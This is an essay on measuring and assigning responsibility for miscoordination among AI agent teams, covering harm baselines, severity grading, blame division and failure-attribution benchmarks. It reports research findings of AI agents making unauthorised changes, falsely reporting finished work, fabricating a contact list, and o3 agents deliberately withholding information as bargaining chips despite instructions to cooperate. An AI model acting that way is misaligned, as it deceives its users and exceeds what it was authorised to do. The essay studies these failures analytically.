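Evaluators seldom know the best joint plan for real work, but they can often find limits on how well it would perform. Suppose two agents share four tasks that take 5, 4, 3 and 3 hours. The tasks total 15 hours, so the agents need at least 7.5. If someone finds a split that takes 8 hours (5 + 3 for one agent and 4 + 3 for the other), the best plan takes between 7.5 and 8. A team that took 10 hours therefore took 2 to 2.5 hours longer than the best plan would have.

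A reference solution provides one of these limits. The joint solutions in CooperBench show that a successful result exists, but not that two agents could have found it with the information they had. As Heng showed with the missing log entry, agents may lack a fact that they can't learn by talking to each other. A fair "best feasible plan" should therefore use only what the agents knew or could have found out, so that the evaluator doesn't count missing information as bad coordination.

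### The price of anarchy

Game theorists have a related measure. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance a network loses because its users each choose their own route. They wanted to separate the cost of poor coordination from the costs of missing information and limited computing power. Their measure is

(cost of the worst Nash equilibrium) / (cost of the best possible outcome).

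The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome. A value of 1 means that the two are equally good. *Worst-case equilibria* first called this measure the coordination ratio, and its 2009 journal version calls it the price of anarchy.

Suppose two agents each have a one-hour job and can use either of two identical machines. If they choose different machines, both jobs finish in an hour. If they choose the same one, the work takes two hours. If they choose at random, they pick the same machine half the time, so the average is 1.5 hours and the ratio of that average to the best possible time is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that for two identical machines this ratio never exceeds 1.5, however many agents there are and however long their jobs. With more machines it can be higher. The best split of many jobs is very hard to compute, so their proofs used two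 simple lower limits on the best possible time: the longest job, and the total work divided by the number of machines.

Their agents are selfish, and each cares only about its own delay. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, apply the same comparison to robots that share one goal. In their example, two robots stand at the same point and want to be further apart, but moving uses energy. If the robots are at *x* and *y*, the cost to the team is

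0.5(*x*² + *y*²) + exp(−((*x* − *y*)/1.5)²).

When neither robot moves, the cost is 1. If one robot moves 0.57 units alone, the cost rises to about 1.03, because the energy it uses outweighs the benefit of the extra distance. If both move 0.57 units in opposite directions, the cost falls to 0.886. So a robot that considers only its own next move stays put, and the team's cost remains about 13% higher than if both had moved.

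When agents share a goal, the best outcome is always an equilibrium. Unlike selfish agents, they never have a reason to abandon it, because no agent could improve on it by changing its strategy alone. They miss it because they settle on a worse equilibrium or don't reach one at all.

The price of anarchy helps a designer see how bad a stable outcome could be, but it doesn't measure a particular run, which can turn out worse than any equilibrium. For example, two drivers who block each other get 0, while drivers at the equilibrium where both toss coins average 0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues found that in team games with three possible actions, most models scored below the reference equilibrium.

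### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who study single agents face the same choice of baseline when they measure side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. A common approach is to penalise the agent according to how far it moves the world away from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three choices, using small simulated worlds:

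- The world as it was at the start. This penalises changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent has an incentive to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that no customer eats it.
- The world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then has an incentive to put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.
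- The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes both incentives, but the evaluator has to project the consequences forward to catch delayed damage.

In the clinic example, the allergy was not in the record before the agents started, and it would still be missing if they had never acted. So the lost update does no harm when measured against either of the first two baselines, and the new phone number even makes the run look like a success. The loss is visible only if you compare the record just before B's save with the record just after it.

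Anyone who uses "no deployment" as a reference point therefore has to specify who would have done the work instead. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which reviews such reference points, describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For the clinic, the equivalent comparison is with staff updating the records themselves. They would probably have entered the allergy, so the patient is worse off with the agents than without them. To estimate the harm over many records, the clinic would also need to know how often its staff make mistakes.

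Later work on single agents has not settled on a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance when an agent is driving a car on a highway. They add that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. And if almost any action changes the world a great deal, a strong penalty on impact leads the agent to do nothing.

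Agents in a deadlock change nothing, so an evaluator who looks only for unwanted changes would give them a perfect score. The evaluator also has to measure how much useful work the team did.

### Events, lost work and damage

Event counts are the easiest measure to collect. Logs can show how many searches two agents both ran, how many saves erased a teammate's change and how often agents deadlocked. But an overwritten comment and an overwritten allergy record each add one to the count, and agents that do little cause few events. In the turn-taking version of *DPBench*, agents that acted at random had no deadlocks but served only 0.048 meals per step. Grok 4.1 served 0.112, although the benchmark recorded a deadlock in a quarter of its episodes. Counting overwrites per save instead of per run partly corrects for differences in activity.

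*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts the unauthorised changes agents make, though it tests agents one at a time. It gives 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it specifies which changes the user has authorised, and software checks every change the agent makes. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something without authorisation. A test that checked only whether agents achieved the user's goal would have missed the difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Both achieved it in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

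The definition of success also affects the measured rate of harm. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure includes runs from 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks and automatically counts their runs as successful. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

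A similar check could catch some coordination failures. Agent B had permission to change only the phone number, so software that compared the record before and after B's save would flag the missing allergy. It would not flag a duplicated search or a deadlock, because neither involves an unauthorised change.

Lost work is easier to compare with a baseline. It includes extra minutes, extra tokens, failed tests and fish the agents could have caught but didn't. But these figures leave out harm to anyone other than the person who wanted the work done. They would miss such harm in the clinic case, where the agents finished on time and at normal cost.

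Measures of damage cover what the team did to shared state or to other people, such as the reserve gap in the energy experiment. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives another example, in which warehouse robots move large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers. Adding up the harm each robot causes when working alone would therefore give zero. Rustagi and Saisubramanian first measure the damage from the robots' combined behaviour, then divide the penalty among them.

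The method needs a model of what counts as damage, either built in or learned from human feedback. Damage measures in general share this weakness, because an evaluator who hasn't thought of blocked corridors won't measure them. Damage measures also miss waste that damages nothing, such as two agents running the same search.

### One total or several figures

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose to report three losses for their energy reserve separately instead of as one total: the energy that homes had to buy from the grid, how far and how often the reserve fell to a damagingly low level, and how much storage capacity it had lost by the end. All three are in kilowatt-hours, so the researchers could have added them, and a single total would have made it easy to rank teams. But any total needs weights, and buying one kilowatt-hour for one night is a different kind of loss from having one kilowatt-hour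 less storage. A total could also have hidden a trade-off between the losses.

Weights are harder to avoid when someone has to choose the best plan. The ideal planner in the energy experiment depended on the two-to-one weighting of bought energy against energy switched off. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead use a ranking, in which robots put their tasks first and reduce side effects only as far as the tasks allow. A ranking is also a strong value judgement, because a small gain on a task can outweigh any number of blocked corridors.

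Some formulas contain weights that are easy to overlook. Mieczkowski and colleagues subtract speedup from token use, which gives the two equal weight. A team that uses three times the tokens to work twice as fast therefore gets the same score as one that uses six times the tokens to work five times as fast. Most users would prefer one to the other, depending on how urgent the job is.

It is usually better to report the figure for each kind of harm separately, then state how much weight one harm would need relative to another to change a decision. Suppose team X finishes 10 minutes late and overwrites one record, while team Y finishes 40 minutes late and overwrites none. Team X is better only if overwriting a record is less bad than a 30-minute delay, which is probably true for a draft blog post but not for a medical record.

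### Grading severity

Safety engineers have long used a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a group of experts rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally they multiply the three ratings, which brings back the problem of weights. A deadly failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection scores 60, the same as a nuisance rated 2, 6 and 5.

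Research on side effects supports using both size and reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues criticise measures that consider only whether damage is permanent, since an agent then gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They propose measuring how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. If *R*(*x*; *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*, the penalty for being in state *x* instead of the baseline *b* is the average over all states of

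max(0, *R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*)).

This penalty ranks the two cases correctly, but it isn't proportional to the damage. Suppose states differ only in which vases are broken. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, namely those in which that vase is intact. Breaking a second raises the share to three-quarters, and breaking a hundred raises it to almost all. The penalty for a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for one, and someone still has to judge how much a vase is worth.

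In a team, reversibility also depends on the other agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that one agent may be able to undo damage that another has caused. For example, a lost update may be easy to repair if a teammate still has the missing change in its notes, but impossible if both agents have finished and the system keeps no old versions.

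*Task Success Is Not Enough* offers a simple measure of who bears the harm. It labels each run by whether anyone outside the user's workspace could see the unauthorised changes, and finds that someone could in 7.6% of runs. It deliberately doesn't estimate how serious the consequences were.

A severity scale for agent teams can combine the size of the harm, how reversible it is, who bears it and how long it takes to detect. The levels below are one possible version, and an organisation would have to set its own limits.

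| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Minutes or a few dollars | Hours of work, or a slow service | Injury, or loss of something many people need |
| Reversibility | Corrects itself, or one step undoes it | Someone has to rebuild it | Nobody can undo it |
| Who bears it | The agents' owner | Colleagues or customers | People who never chose to use the agents |
| Detection | During the run | Before anyone relies on the result | After someone has relied on it |

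It makes more sense to grade the size of the harm first and then raise the grade if the harm is hard to undo, falls on outsiders or is likely to stay hidden. Averaging the four rows would be a mistake, because a loss can be permanent without being serious, as when agents use tokens on a duplicated search.

### Three runs graded

Suppose two agents research a question that needs 40 different searches, and each agent runs one search a minute. Each runs 30, including 20 that the other also runs, so they finish in 30 minutes after 60 searches. With a perfect split they would have finished in 20 minutes after 40 searches, so they took 50% longer and ran 50% more searches than necessary. One agent working alone would have taken 40 minutes, so the team was still faster. The harm gets a low grade because the loss is small, falls on the owner, and is immediately visible in the logs.

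In the clinic, the lost work is tiny, since agent A needs only a minute to enter the allergy again, but the possible damage is much larger. One edit repairs the record if someone notices the gap in time, but if a doctor prescribes penicillin first, the patient may suffer a permanent injury. The patient never chose to use the agents, and the gap may stay hidden for months because the record looks normal. The severity grade should be high even if this patient never needs penicillin. Otherwise, two identical runs would get different grades because of what a doctor happened to prescribe. To avoid this, an evaluator can record the actual injury separately from the exposure, which here is one patient whose allergy is missing from the record for, say, 90 days.

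The shared search allowance is harder to grade. Ten agents use up their 1,000 queries in 40 minutes and then wait 20 minutes for more. The total of 200 agent-minutes of waiting overstates the harm, because no plan could have given the team more than 1,000 queries in that hour. The team loses nothing if every query was useful and the agents had nothing else to do. It loses something if some queries were duplicates, or if the report is due and the last fact-check has to wait. The grade is low if nobody else uses the service, because the allowance refills by itself and the agents notice the problem as soon as the service refuses a query. It would be high if an emergency hotline depended on the same allowance and lost access for 20 minutes.

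| | Duplicated search | Overwritten allergy | Drained allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 repeated searches | 1 lost update | 1 exhausted allowance |
| Lost work | 10 minutes, 20 searches | About 1 minute | 0 to 20 minutes |
| Damage to others | None | Possible injury | None, unless others share it |
| Severity | Low | High | Low, or high if others depend on it |

The missing allergy is worse than the duplicated search, but only the measure of damage ranks them in that order. The duplicated search looks worse when harm is measured by number of events or lost work.

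### How many runs, and what counts as one

Luck also affects how well a team appears to coordinate. Two drivers who toss coins to choose a side pass each other safely half the time, so one successful run is almost no evidence that they have a convention. Evaluators need to repeat each task many times under each arrangement. Sun and colleagues ran every combination of task, model and arrangement 50 times. Even so, if agents succeed about half the time on a pass-or-fail task, the difference in success rates between two sets of 50 runs has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a small loss may be due to chance.

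Agents in the same run are not independent observations. In the energy experiment, each condition has 960 sets of decisions (four agents over 24 rounds in each of ten runs), but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat them as ten observations because everything within a run depends on the same reserve.

Counting agents instead of episodes makes results look more certain than they are. In *DPBench*, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 47%. An evaluator who counted the five agents in each episode separately could report that 25 of 100 agents got stuck, with an interval of 17% to 34%. The rate is the same, but the interval is less than half as wide. It would also no longer include the 13% rate for random play, so GPT-5.2 would wrongly appear clearly worse than chance.

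Separate runs may also not be statistically independent if their tasks are similar. *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its 201 tasks from 47 templates and treats each template as one unit in its statistics. The 652 feature pairs in CooperBench come from only 34 groups of features. A group of six features yields 15 pairs, with each feature in five of them, so one unusually hard feature can lower the score on five tasks.

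Averages can hide rare but severe harm. If 99 runs go perfectly and one wipes out a customer database, the average loss may look acceptable, so evaluators should also report the worst runs. When the possible harm is severe, even a test with no failures is weak evidence of safety. A team that causes no serious harm in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, a clinic that ran the team 50 times a day would have one or two serious failures a day on average.

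## Who is responsible when every agent followed its instructions?

Suppose the clinic finds that the penicillin allergy is missing from the patient's record. "Who is responsible?" could mean what caused the entry to disappear, who deserves blame, or who should repair the record and compensate the patient. The answers may differ. Agent B's save erased the entry, but the engineer who let two agents edit one record without a version check may deserve the blame, and the clinic may have to pay.

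### What caused the harm

Under a common legal test, an action is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that action. B's save passes, because without it the allergy would still be in the record. Whether A's save passes depends on how the harm is defined, because without that save the allergy would never have been in the record. If the harm is the loss of a saved change, both saves were necessary, since A's supplied the change and B's erased it. The timing of both agents' work also passes, because both changes would have survived if either agent had waited for the other to finish before opening the record.

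The test works less well for the lake in GovSim, where five agents take 12 tons of fish each and the safe total is 50 tons. If any one agent had taken 10 tons, the total would have been 58 and the stock would still have shrunk. No single agent's excess was therefore necessary for the decline, although the five together fully explain it. Even if four agents had cut back to 10 tons, the total would have been 52, still above the safe level.

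One way to assign responsibility is to calculate how much each agent's excess catch reduced the stock, which fell from 100 tons to 80. If one agent had taken only 10 tons, 42 would have remained and doubled to 84. Each excess therefore reduced the stock by 4 tons, and the five together account for the full loss of 20. This method works here because the damage grows in proportion to the excess catch, but it fails when the damage comes all at once, for example if a fish stock dies out once enough agents overfish.

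The result also depends on what the agent would have done instead. If one agent had taken nothing, the total would have been 48 and the lake would have refilled. Removing any one agent's whole catch would therefore have prevented the decline, although removing only its excess would not have.

### Dividing the harm

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, but it can also divide a harm among several causes. The method adds the causes one at a time and assigns each the harm that appears when it is added. Each cause's share is the average of the amounts it is assigned across every possible order.

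Suppose a lost update causes harm *H* and happens only if both agents write. If A's write comes first, the harm appears when B's is added, so B is assigned *H*. In the other order, A is assigned *H*. Averaging the two orders assigns *H*/2 to each agent.

Now suppose the harm also depended on the designer leaving out a lock. The three causes can be added in six orders, and the harm appears only when the last one is added. Each cause comes last in two of the six orders, so A, B and the designer each bear *H*/3.

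The agents' shares fell although they did nothing differently. If the harm also needed a manager's decision to run both agents at once, each share would fall to *H*/4. The shares also depend on how the parties are counted. If one company runs both agents, it bears 2*H*/3 when the agents count separately. If the company counts as a single party, it and the designer bear *H*/2 each.

Small changes in behaviour can also change the shares substantially. Suppose three agents draw on an allowance of 1,000 queries, and going over it cuts them all off. A uses 700, B 400 and C 300. A and B together exceed the limit, but A and C only reach it, so adding C's queries never takes a total over the limit. A and B bear *H*/2 each, and C bears nothing. If C makes one more query, A and C together also exceed the limit. A's share then rises to 2*H*/3, B's falls to *H*/6, and C's rises from zero to *H*/6.

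A share of causation is therefore a poor measure of fault. It doesn't depend on what anyone knew, what they ought to have done, or how hard it would have been to act differently. An engineer who forgot the lock and a saboteur who removed it would each get *H*/3. In the clinic, neither agent had any sign that the other was editing the record, while the designer could have foreseen the clash. The designer could therefore bear all the fault even if the shares of causation are equal.

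### From cause to blame

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, add what people believed and what it would have cost them to act differently. They start from a formula by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for a single agent. Let *δ* be how much more likely the agent believed the harm to be under its chosen action than under an alternative. If the alternative would have cost *c* more, the degree of blame is

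*δ* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

where *N* sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The agent's overall blame is the highest value for any alternative. An evaluator can also use the beliefs that the agent should have had, so a drunk driver who felt safe doesn't escape blame.

Suppose *N* is 100, and agent B had good reason to put the chance of a clash at 1% and could have removed the risk at a cost of 5. Its blame for the lost entry is 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.01. The designer knew that agents would edit thousands of records and could have put the chance of losing at least one entry at 90%. If a version check would have prevented this at a cost of 20, the designer's blame for such a loss is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

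The single-agent formula for blame fails for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish die if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own choice makes almost no difference. The formula therefore assigns each of them almost no blame, although together they could have saved the fish.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first, taking into account how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group's blame is low if the fishermen share no language, because coordinating would be very hard, and high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. For AI agents, the group's blame therefore depends partly on whether they can communicate. The four agents that ran down the shared energy reserve couldn't exchange messages, so by this measure they carry less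 blame as a group than agents that could have agreed on a limit.

The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. It is the only method that meets three conditions:

- The members' shares add up to the group's blame.
- Renaming the members doesn't change their shares.
- If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another, that member's share is at least as large.

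In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but it fails because five members vote no. A member who voted no gets a blame score of 0.073 if switching to yes would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost her 500. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. Similarly, an agent that took only its fair share of a resource might bear some blame if it could easily have proposed a quota.

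In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov (2018) argues that a group is to blame for a harm only if it had a way to prevent the harm and knew what that way was. Agents A and B could have prevented the lost update by taking turns, but neither knew that the other was editing the record, so by this standard they are not to blame.

These methods have limits. Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action, while an LLM agent may take hundreds. They also discuss the philosopher David Cooper's objection that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as a stew's flavour can't be divided among its ingredients.

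It is also doubtful that software can deserve blame, and blaming it has little effect. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are temporary. Blaming an agent is useful mainly when it leads to a person or organisation that can change how the agent works.

### Many hands

Organisations had this difficulty long before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls it the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge each official personally, by whether they helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily.

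Each criterion has matching excuses. An official might say "it would have happened without me", which denies causation, or "I couldn't have known", which denies that the harm was voluntary. Each of the five agents on the lake can use the first excuse for its excess catch, and agent B can plead ignorance. The clinic's designer can use neither excuse, because a version check would have prevented the loss and lost updates are a well-known problem.

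Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The clinic case looks like a void if you consider only agents A and B, but it looks more like fragmented responsibility once you include the people around them. The designer, for instance, is responsible for the missing version check, and a manager is responsible for deploying the two agents without testing them together.

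### Finding the agent and the step automatically

A team's log can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. Experts labelled the decisive error in each run and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models then had to identify the error and the agent from the log.

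Newer methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps in the log reused earlier results, then trace the failure backwards. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows handoffs and repeated details to select the steps that shaped the final result, so the model has less to read. Luo, Ling and Fang tested this on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of runs that average 156 steps.

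| | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built teams | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all teams | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | about 52% | 22–24% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because they use different models, and Luo and colleagues gave theirs the correct answer to each Who&When task. Some of the improvement comes from better models. When Luo and colleagues simply gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log, it found the right agent in 65.8% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 28.3%.

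High accuracy can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the cause of failure, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They also replayed 596 failed runs by single customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job, and no action had put the goal out of reach.

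Experts often disagree about which step was decisive in a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who labeled 289 logs disagreed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper concludes that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

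*Who&When Pro* avoids this ambiguity by creating each of its 12,326 failed runs deliberately, inserting an error into a run that had succeeded. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, it includes only errors that turned success into failure. Every run therefore has a known decisive error, but the dataset can't show how often real failures have a decisive error.

### Does miscoordination have a decisive error?

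The assumption that a failure has one decisive error fits cases that start with one agent's mistake, such as an agent falsely reporting that it finished its work or o3 making up the contact list.

Blaming a single step doesn't fit most of the failures where every agent followed its instructions. In the clinic example, several changes would have preserved the allergy entry, such as starting either agent later or having B reread the record before saving, but none of the original steps was clearly a mistake. A program that must blame one step would probably choose B's save. Changing only B might prevent the same loss next time, but A could still overwrite B's changes if it saved last.

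In a deadlock, any of the agents involved could be held responsible. If five philosophers each hold one fork, any one of them could have prevented the deadlock by leaving a fork on the table. Choosing the earliest step would blame whoever moved first, but there is no earliest step if they all moved at once. The shrinking fish stock has the reverse problem, because no single agent could have stopped the decline by correcting its catch.

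Zhang and colleagues also assume that one agent acts at a time, which suits teams whose agents take turns in a conversation. When agents act at the same time, their actions don't form a single sequence, and a log that lists them in order may not show the overlap that caused the harm.

An investigator could instead look for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the harm. For the lost update, one change might have been enough, such as making either agent wait or adding a version check. For the lake, one set requires all five agents to eliminate their excess catches, and another requires only an enforced quota of 10 tons per agent. This list is more useful than the name of one agent because an engineer can compare the cost of each remedy.

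### Diffuse causation and accountability in advance

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why an investigation may fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems. Reid and colleagues call the third diffuse causation, and write that the harm can then be attributed only to the participating agents together.

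That is reasonable if we consider only the agents, but it leaves out the people who arranged their work. A designer who omitted a quota or a version check also helped cause the harm, and an investigator can often name that person even when they can't single out an agent.

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations decide in advance who will be accountable for a failure. This could be the system's owner, the person who approves its use, or the person in charge of a particular safeguard. The organisation could then respond to a failure without having to find one decisive agent. High-impact cases might also go to a human reviewer.

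For the clinic, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Prevent agents from saving over newer records | Owner of the records software |
| Test the agents together before use | Manager who approves their use |
| Watch for missing entries and stop the agents if necessary | Supervisor on duty |
| Repair records and inform patients | Clinic's records manager |

The plan still needs good logs. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier linked to a named owner. Without these identifiers, two copies that use the same account look identical in the logs, and an investigator may find the harmful save but not the owner of the agent that made it.

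Naming someone in advance can also create a scapegoat. A supervisor who must approve hundreds of saves an hour can't check them properly and will look negligent after any failure. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and giving reviewers the power to stop agents or undo their actions. Whoever is responsible for a safeguard also needs the authority and budget to install it.

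### The case for holding the deployer responsible

When one organisation runs all the agents, there is a strong case for making it pay for the harm they cause together. It sets the agents' goals and permissions and decides which files they share. The company that made the underlying model can test the model on its own, but may not know that a clinic will run two copies on the same records.

It would also be unfair to make the patient prove which agent erased the allergy, because only the clinic has the logs. The clinic could avoid paying by keeping poor records if victims had to identify the agent at fault to be compensated.

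Making the deployer pay also gives it a reason to prevent harm. Suppose lost entries cause an average of $50,000 of injuries a year, and a version check that would prevent them costs $5,000. Installing the check saves a clinic $45,000 if it has to compensate patients, but otherwise the clinic loses $5,000 by installing it.

But the clinic may have bought a finished product that it can't change, while the vendor could add the check for every customer at once. The clinic could compensate the patient and then recover the money from the vendor under their contract. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying that agent, which supports sharing the cost.

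Another objection is that a careful deployer may have to pay for harm it couldn't reasonably have prevented. But a duty to pay doesn't have to imply blame, and it can move the cost from the patient to the organisation that benefits from the agents. The same standard should still apply to agents and people, because a clinic that has to pay for entries its agents lose but not for those its staff forget might keep using staff even if agents are more reliable.

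### When the agents belong to several organisations

The case for holding one deployer responsible is weaker when five companies each run an agent that draws on the same resource. Each company controls only its own agent and may not see the others' logs. A company can also enter such an arrangement without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in its system when a customer or supplier is using their own agent.

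Suppose the five agents on the lake belong to five companies, and the other people who fish there lose $20 million because the fish stock shrank. If each company's excess catch did equal damage, each could owe $4 million. But if one company is bankrupt, the victims recover only $16 million.

Some legal systems avoid this with joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any responsible party. That party can then try to recover part of it from the others. The victims could claim all $20 million from one solvent company, and if the four solvent companies split the cost equally, each would pay $5 million. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that degrees of blame could matter when the companies divide the cost. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley shares fit some earlier court decisions in cases where the damage one party caused depended on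 what others had done before.

Sharing the bill doesn't settle whether any company did wrong. If the companies had agreed on a quota of 10 tons, an agent that took 12 would have broken it, and its owner would be at fault. Without a quota, each company can say that its agent stayed within its instructions and that the decline would have continued even if it alone had cut back. The strongest complaint may then be against whoever controls access to the lake and could have set a limit for everyone.

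A similar argument applies when the clinic's agent and a laboratory's agent edit the same record on a third company's platform. Only the platform's operator can add a version check, so it makes sense for the operator to be responsible for that safeguard, and for the clinic and the laboratory to be responsible for what their own agents write. The three can put these responsibilities in a contract before any agent starts work, along with a duty to share logs after a failure.

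On the open internet, agents may meet without a contract or a common operator. Reid and colleagues describe this environment as having no central governing authority, so protection depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. If hundreds of unrelated agents overload a free public service, the service's provider can limit each user's requests but may be unable to trace the agents' owners or recover the cost of the outage.

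## Do better models or better arrangements reduce miscoordination?

An organisation that wants to prevent these failures can wait for models that coordinate better or change how its agents work together, for instance by having one agent divide the tasks.

Hammond and colleagues expect better models to reduce miscoordination. Agents with a shared goal mostly need to know each other's plans, and language models can exchange and read text far faster than people. Agents that reason well about others may also predict a partner's actions without asking, especially if both use the same underlying model. More capable agents may do worse together when their goals differ, because each can use its abilities against the others, but agents with a shared goal have no reason to do this.

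Hammond and colleagues still see near-term risks, particularly when agents must act within a split second or can't share information because of cost or privacy. Agents also have to know which decisions need coordinating, and that may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

Better models could also end miscoordination without becoming better teammates. If one agent can do the whole job quickly enough, nobody needs a team.

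### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game that made helping a teammate as easy as they could. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces of information out of 100 spread among the agents. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent adds $10,000 to its own revenue for each finished task it submits, but every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

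The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that did this completed 204 tasks per game. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 161 on average, and groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate by having software take over half of the exchange. In one version, the software requested every missing piece of information for the agents, so a group could fail only by not sending information or not submitting finished tasks. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so a group could fail only by not asking or not submitting. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the program's 204.

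| | Normal game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

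Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information when asked but was poor at getting what it needed. o3 could ask and submit almost perfectly, but often didn't send information. Its written reasoning suggests this was partly deliberate, since 39.3% of its recorded thoughts contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first. One o3 agent planned to keep an item as "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such language from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

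o3-mini is harder to explain. In the normal game it answered 94.6% of requests, and it almost never wrote about withholding. Yet its score fell by two-thirds when software made the requests, and it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it could have finished, down from 95.4%. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate. But the software sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, so the volume of messages may simply have overwhelmed the model. The experiment therefore separates asking from sending more cleanly than it separates inability from unwillingness.

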